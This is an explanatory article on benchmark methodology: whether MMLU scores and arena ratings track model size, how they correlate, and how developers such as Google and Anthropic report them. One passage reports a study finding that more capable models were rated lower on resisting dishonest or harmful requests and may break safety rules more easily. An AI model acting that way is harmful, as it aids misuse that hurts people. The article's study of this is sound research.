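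Memorised test questions could explain an MMLU score like Phi-3-mini's. Its successor, Phi-3.5-mini, has the same number of parameters and scored 11.2 points lower on MMLU-CF, a new exam from Zhao and colleagues, than on MMLU. GPT-4o's score fell more, so Phi-3.5-mini's MMLU score doesn't seem to depend unusually heavily on memory of the questions. But MMLU-CF questions also have four lettered options, so Phi-3.5-mini may still benefit from practice with that format.

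Other comparisons between small and large models changed more. Qwen2 72B led Gemma 2 27B by 7 points on MMLU, but the two tied on the new exam.

Models with equal MMLU scores can also differ widely on other tasks. Microsoft acknowledged in its technical report on Phi-3 that the small model lacks the capacity to store many facts, and gave its low score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, as an example. MMLU lists possible answers, which help the model recall the right one, whereas on TriviaQA the model must produce the name or date itself. Stanford HAI's comparison is good evidence that models now need far fewer parameters to reach a given MMLU score, but weak evidence that Phi-3-mini could replace PaLM in other work.

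### What MMLU adds to knowing a model's size

Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so an MMLU score might predict other results only because it reflects size. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Gold vs. Translation*, which tested whether machine-translated versions of MMLU in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian could stand in for tests that people had written in those languages.

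They tested 29 instruction-tuned models in four size classes. Seven had at least 70 billion parameters, eight had 15 to 32 billion, seven had 7 to 9 billion and seven had less than about 1.7 billion. For each local test, they first predicted the models' scores from two things, the logarithm of the model's size and its score on a reading test in the same language. They then added the translated MMLU score:

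> local score = constant + α × log(size) + β × reading score + γ × translated MMLU score

If the predictions improve, MMLU contains information that size and language skill don't. The table shows how well the translated MMLU ranking agreed with each local ranking (Kendall's τ), and how much more of the variation in local scores the researchers could explain after adding MMLU:

| Local test | Kendall's τ | Extra variation explained | Evidence |
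|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 12.8 points | Robust |
| Lithuanian exam questions | 0.87 | 7.6 points | Robust |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4.1 points | Robust |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 2.4 points | Robust |
| Estonian questions from an international collection | 0.72 | 5.9 points | Marginal |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 0.9 points | Marginal |
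| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3.5 points | None |

The researchers called an effect robust only if it was statistically significant, held up when they resampled the models, and stayed significant when they left out any one of 17 model families.

The Estonian school exams show why a high correlation between two tests can mislead. Models ranked similarly on MMLU and the exams (τ = 0.88), but model size and reading skill alone explained 95.4 percent of the variation in exam scores, so most of the agreement would have appeared even if MMLU had measured little else. MMLU explained about half of the remaining variation, which is useful to someone choosing between models of the same size.

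For facts about Sweden, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The Swedish test was also the only local test without answer options, so either its subject or its format could be the cause. A model may have learned what MMLU covers without learning about Swedish celebrities, or it may be good at choosing among options and bad at recalling names. Many of the Norwegian quiz questions also require local knowledge, but MMLU helped predict those scores.

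MMLU scores may be predictive partly because they reflect the general quality of a model's training. Developers can train two models of equal size on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will probably do better on both tests. When the researchers also accounted for the English MMLU score, the translated version still improved the predictions for the same six local tests. With only 29 models, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the four robust results are good evidence that MMLU scores reflect more than parameter count.

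### How far votes and tests agree

The same problem affects studies that compare human ratings with benchmark scores. Suppose each measure depends on a shared ability and on other things that are unrelated between the two. If s is the standard deviation of the shared ability across the models, and e is that of everything else in each measure, the correlation between the measures is

> r = s² / (s² + e²)

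If a study includes both tiny and huge models, the spread in their ability (s) may be three times the spread from error in each measure (e), which gives a correlation of 0.9 between votes and test scores. Among models of similar size, s may equal e, and the correlation is 0.5. If s is half of e, it is 0.2. The votes and tests are equally good in all three cases, so the correlations differ only because of which models were chosen.

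*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura et al., 2025) found that most benchmarks, including many MMLU subjects, correlated strongly with human preferences. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared each model with GPT-3.5, judging over 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. But the study covered only four models, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

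Meta trained all four in much the same way, so size was the main difference between them. Any two measures that improve steadily with size will correlate strongly across these models, even if they have nothing else in common. The study therefore supports the conclusion that enlarging a model improves both its test scores and its appeal. It can't show whether a small model that matches a large one on MMLU will also match it in votes.

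The researchers also found that three dimensions accounted for all the correlations between 160 benchmark scores and 55 human scores. Three is the most there could be with four models, since four points can differ from their average in at most three independent directions. The researchers also predicted the human scores from about 150 benchmark scores, fitting on three models at a time and testing on the fourth. The predictions were mostly close, but they warn against reading much into this with so few models.

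Model size can't explain the exceptions so easily. Ratings for safety and for resisting dishonest or harmful requests tended to be lower for models with higher benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models might break safety rules more easily, or that safety tests might be poor.

*DualEval* covers a more varied group of 18 models from several developers, ranging from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena, ranked the models on benchmarks and compared these rankings with Arena's public rankings for similar requests. The rank correlation was 0.76 for coding, 0.68 for mathematics and 0.70 for other subjects. A correlation of 0.70 among 18 models could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.9 in a larger group. The benchmarks were newer and harder than MMLU, which would separate such models poorly. Compar:IA's rankings agreed with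 other tests to a similar or lesser degree.

Fradkin and colleagues compared the average accuracy of each model's answers in Arena battles, as scored by another language model, with an index of seven benchmarks. Across 106 models, the two correlated at 0.66. Models that do well on benchmarks therefore tend to give more accurate answers to ordinary requests, but people also vote on other qualities. In the simulation that matched answers to each user's tastes, the chosen models averaged 63 points on the index, compared with 70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

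Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) held model size constant in *RSI Arena*. They gave ten AI agents the same base model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for any one word, and six days to turn it into a chatbot. People compared the ten chatbots in blind battles, and the researchers tested them on 20 benchmarks. Differences in training alone put the best and worst chatbots 208 rating points apart after style control, so the best should win 77 percent of battles between them.

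Summaries of each model's performance on 12 of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the style-controlled ratings. This is about as high as in *DualEval*, even though all the models here were the same size, so votes and tests can agree without differences in model size. However, the models varied a lot in quality, which also raises a correlation.

Some benchmarks matched voters' preferences much more closely than others. Scores on WildBench, where a language model judges answers to chat requests, had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ratings before style control. For the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, the correlation was 0.10. One of the ten models scored 66.7 percent on AIME, three times as much as NVIDIA's own chat version of the base model, but came eighth with voters. Its reasoning was so long that it sometimes reached the length limit, and the arena had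 to prompt it for a final answer. The typical length of a model's answers had a correlation of 0.78 with the ratings before style control, slightly higher than the 0.73 for the summary of 12 benchmarks.

The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve them. In a second round of battles, the correlation between benchmarks and style-controlled ratings fell from 0.72 to 0.30. With ten models, that fall could be chance. But Huang and colleagues also found no clear link between how much a model improved on the benchmarks and how much it improved with voters (correlation −0.19).

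One model gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's version, as its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its benchmark summary score rose by only 4 points, on a scale where NVIDIA's version scores 100. Another model gained 68 rating points, but its benchmark score fell by 18, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the marking software expected, though voters could presumably still read them.

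None of these studies compares small and large models with equal benchmark scores. Compar:IA's 11,000 battles between large and small models could help. Researchers could select the pairs with equal scores and count how often people preferred the larger model, separately for easy and hard requests.

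## How developers report the two scores

Most people see these scores in a developer's announcement of a new model. The developer decides which tests to include, how to run them and which competing models to show for comparison.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's MMLU score of 90.04 percent with 86.4 percent for GPT-4. Mai and Liang point out that this was not a controlled comparison. GPT-4's score came from the usual test with five examples. For Gemini Ultra, Google had the model write 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed on an answer, Google counted that answer. Otherwise, it counted the answer the model gave without reasoning.

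Google's technical report on Gemini gave figures for both models under both settings:

| Setting | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought per question | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points in the first row and trails it by 2.7 points in the second. Gemini Ultra's 3.6-point lead in the announcement came from comparing its higher score with GPT-4's lower one.

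Only the score of 90.04 percent exceeded the estimated human expert score of 89.8 percent, and the margin was smaller than the sampling error of about half a point. The method also required about 450,000 chains of thought for the whole exam, whereas a chatbot normally makes one attempt at a user's question.

Different groups have reported different five-shot MMLU scores for the same model. For Gemini Pro, Google reported 71.8 percent, Mai and Liang 70.0 percent, and Akter and colleagues 65.2 percent.

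### What appears beside a score today

In a change from earlier practice, the documents for Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family of 2026, leave the original MMLU out of their results tables. They list MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into 14 languages, and give arena ratings for the two largest models. The 31-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 percent on MMLU-Pro and 88.4 percent on MMMLU.

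The table shows the information given alongside the scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), model card (*Gemma 4 31B*) and release page (*Gemma 4*).

| Score | Reasoning setting | Number of examples | Scoring method | Date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, technical report | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MMLU-Pro and MMMLU, model card | Only for Gemma 3 | No | No | No | No |
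| "MMMLU", release page | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Arena rating, technical report | Only for some rivals | – | – | June 19, 2026 | Yes |
| Arena rating, release page | Yes | – | – | April 2, 2026 | No |

Developers report arena ratings in more detail than MMLU scores, probably because Arena publishes a date and a confidence interval that they can copy. Developers who run MMLU themselves have to calculate the error on their own.

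"MMMLU" is in quotation marks because the release page seems to have the wrong label. The other two documents list the same figures, from 85.2 percent for the largest model to 60.0 for the smallest, as MMLU-Pro. The 31B model's actual MMMLU score is 3.2 points higher. Anyone who compared the release page with another developer's MMMLU results would therefore be comparing scores from two different exams.

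The reasoning setting matters for comparisons with the previous generation, because the Gemma 4 models reasoned before answering and Gemma 3 did not. According to the technical report, the smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. E2B scored 37.5 percent against 20.8 on a mathematics competition, where reasoning helps most, but it trailed on both exams in the MMLU family, by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 3.3 on MMMLU.

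The "tenth" also depends on which parameters one counts. E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, a figure that excludes its large lookup tables. With the tables included, it has 5.1 billion, about a fifth of Gemma 3's 27 billion.

Comparisons between developers are harder still. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, Raschka compares Gemma 4 31B's 85.2 percent on MMLU-Pro with the 86.1 percent that Alibaba reports for Qwen3.5 27B, but treats the comparison as rough because each company ran the test itself. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a gap of 0.9 points is also about as large as chance could plausibly produce if the two results were independent.

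Arena voters preferred the other model, and by a much clearer margin. In April 2026, Gemma 4 31B was rated 1,451 and Qwen3.5 27B 1,404, so Gemma should win about 57 percent of votes between them. Which of two similarly sized models appears better can therefore depend on which score a developer chooses to advertise.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 93.2 percent on GMMLU, another multilingual version of MMLU, according to a summary posted in a Hacker News discussion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model includes a dated list of corrections. One of them changes the reasoning effort at which the model did best on the Vending-Bench test from "max" to "high". This correction is useful because readers might assume that the highest setting always gives the highest score.

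Anthropic has also published standard errors for at least one test. Vellum, a software company that reviewed the benchmark table for Claude Fable 5.1, quotes a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent, Claude Opus 5 29.0 and Fable 5 24.7. Given those errors, Fable 5.1's lead is real, but the order of the other two is uncertain.

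### Charts of rating against size

The Gemma 4 release page has a chart that plots arena ratings on the vertical axis against total parameters on the horizontal axis. The horizontal scale is logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplies the size by ten. The best position is the top left, where models are small and highly rated, and a shaded area there contains only the two large Gemma 4 models. Google writes in its launch post, *Gemma 4*, that Gemma 4 "outcompetes models 20x its size".

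That is a fair description of total parameters. But many of the largest open-weight models use only a small part of their parameters for any one word. The technical report gives both numbers, along with these ratings from June:

| Model | Arena rating | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1,451 ± 8 | 31 billion | 31 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking | 1,450 ± 4 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
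| Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B | 1,444 ± 4 | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1,438 ± 8 | 26 billion | 4 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Thinking | 1,436 ± 5 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,366 ± 4 | 27 billion | 27 billion |

Kimi K2.5 has 32 times as many total parameters as Gemma 4 31B, but the two do about the same amount of computation per word. On a chart of active parameters, Gemma 4 31B would move to the right of the big Qwen model, which uses about half as many. Gemma 4 26B-A4B would still compare well, because it has about the same rating as DeepSeek V4 Flash with less than a third of the active parameters.

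The right axis depends on the buyer's constraints. Total parameters determine how much memory a model needs, and Google's selling point is that these models fit on a single high-end graphics processor. Active parameters are a better guide to speed and running costs.

Neither count includes how much the model writes. The computation for an answer is roughly proportional to active parameters times the number of tokens, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply begins. Arena now lists some models separately for each reasoning setting, which gives an idea of how much the extra text raises the score. In the weekly table that IT之家 published in early September 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505 points on its "high" setting and 1,498 without that label. With a 7-point difference, the higher-rated entry would be expected to win about 51 of 100 votes between the two. Both entries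 had the same price per token, so the table doesn't show how much more the "high" setting costs to use.

A chart could instead show cost per answer, which would also let it include closed models of undisclosed size. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, comes close to this. It gives the model's score of 65 on an index of several tests, along with an average cost of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. The model wrote 275 million tokens over the whole index, compared with a median of 73 million for other models.

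Reported scores also depend on the date, and ranks especially so. At launch in April, Google advertised Gemma 4 31B as the third-best open model on the text leaderboard and the 26B model as the sixth. By June 19 they had fallen to eighth and eleventh among the open entries in the technical report because newer models had entered above them, although their own ratings had moved by no more than three points.

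### Whether the tested model is the one people get

Meta's entry of a customised version of Llama 4 on the arena raised the question of whether a rating belongs to the model available to users. Open-weight releases raise a milder form of this question. Google DeepMind publishes compressed versions of Gemma 4 that cut the 31B model's memory needs from 64 to about 19 gigabytes, and reports minimal loss of quality. The published ratings don't specify which version voters saw, so someone who runs the compressed one on a home computer can't tell from the rating whether it applies to that version.

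The complication with Claude is the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable, the version for the general public, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how these safeguards caused trouble for people testing the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any prompt that the safeguards flagged. The coding app recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers had to search for it. Testers who connected their software directly to the model got a refusal instead. They could then mark the question wrong or send it to Opus 4.8.

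It is reasonable either to count refusals as failures, which measures what Fable does alone, or to use the fallback, which measures what a customer would receive. The choice could matter even on MMLU, where a model could lose up to 1.2 points if safeguards blocked all 166 virology questions. Artificial Analysis includes the setting in the entry's name, "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)".

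### Guidance and shared formats

Official guidance on running such tests is recent. On January 30, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft called AI 800-2 and invited comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft offers voluntary guidance on choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

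In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide that builds on the draft. The guide separates how answers are scored from how models are prompted and set up, which developers often mix. It says testers should always score answers the same way for every model, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what a model can do, a tester may need a prompt that suits it, because a bad prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

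By this standard, Google was entitled to look for the method that gave Gemini Ultra its highest score, but it shouldn't have compared the result with a GPT-4 score from an ordinary test. The same applies to comparing Gemma 4 with Gemma 3. Turning reasoning on for the model that has it is a sensible way to show what each product can do, but the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from longer answers.

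The guide also warns testers about saturated exams, which supports dropping MMLU for the strongest models. But without MMLU scores, readers can't compare those models with the models of 2020 or 2023 on the same scale. MMLU would remain informative for very small models, which still score far below the maximum.

A second NIST report, AI 800-3, estimates a model's "generalized accuracy" over a larger pool of similar questions. It uses a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, as item response theory does. NIST tested this method on 22 leading models and three tests, one of them a short multilingual version of MMLU, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

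Developers rarely report the settings needed to repeat a test, judging by the largest audit so far. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one of these settings was missing, such as the prompt or the limit on answer length. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported a result, the developers' records included none of the settings, while the outside groups' records included 16.6 percent of them.

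Some of the gaps may be in the database, which relies on volunteers and automatic converters and may have missed settings buried in appendices. The audit's other main finding, which depends less on the database being complete, is that only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and test. Readers therefore usually have nothing to check a score against. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold in about half of the cases.

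Reuel and colleagues propose a shared format to fix this. Each score gets a record of who ran the test and with what settings, plus a path from the general family of tests to the exact measure. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" refers to accuracy on MATH-500. Such a path would have made the wrong label on the Gemma release page easy to spot. Much of the record comes from existing files, which is sensible because earlier schemes asked developers to fill in long forms and few did.

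Reports of arena ratings should also give the leaderboard, the date, the number of votes, and the rating with and without style control. Jung and colleagues suggest letting readers set the weights, and built a page where people choose the kinds of request they care about and watch the ranking change. Only ten practitioners tried it, so it is too early to know whether it leads to better choices.

### A claim rewritten

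Suppose the developer of an invented model, Finch 9B, announces:

> Finch 9B matches Heron 400B, a model 44 times its size. It scores 87.1 percent on MMLU against Heron's 86.2, and its arena rating is 1,452 against 1,455.

All four numbers could be correct, and a reader still couldn't tell whether the claim is. Here is a version that someone could check:

Finch has 9 billion parameters and uses all of them for each word. Heron has 400 billion and uses 20 billion. Finch's developer tested the public version of each model on all 14,042 MMLU questions on November 16, 2026. The test without reasoning used five examples and letter scoring. The test with reasoning used no examples, one answer per question and the same program to find the chosen option. The arena ratings are for the same versions with reasoning on and come from the November 20 text leaderboard, with style control. The prompts, answers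 and marks for every question are public.

| | Finch 9B | Heron 400B | Finch's lead, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, without reasoning | 79.8% | 86.2% | −6.4 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU, with reasoning | 87.1% | 90.3% | −3.2 ± 0.5 |
| Arena, all requests | 1,452 ± 7 | 1,455 ± 5 | −3 ± 9 |
| Arena, hard requests | 1,448 ± 11 | 1,481 ± 8 | −33 ± 14 |
| Average MMLU answer with reasoning | 1,900 tokens | 600 tokens | |

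Finch appeared to lead on MMLU because its score with reasoning was compared to Heron's score without reasoning. Heron scores higher when both models use reasoning and when neither does. The MMLU intervals come from comparing the two models question by question, so anyone with the published marks can recalculate them.

The arena claim is better supported. Voters like the two models about equally overall, although Heron should win about 55 percent of votes on hard requests. Finch also needs far less memory, which may be all that matters to someone with a laptop. It isn't necessarily cheaper to run, because it needs about 40 percent more computation per exam answer (9 billion parameters times 1,900 tokens, compared with 20 billion times 600 for Heron).
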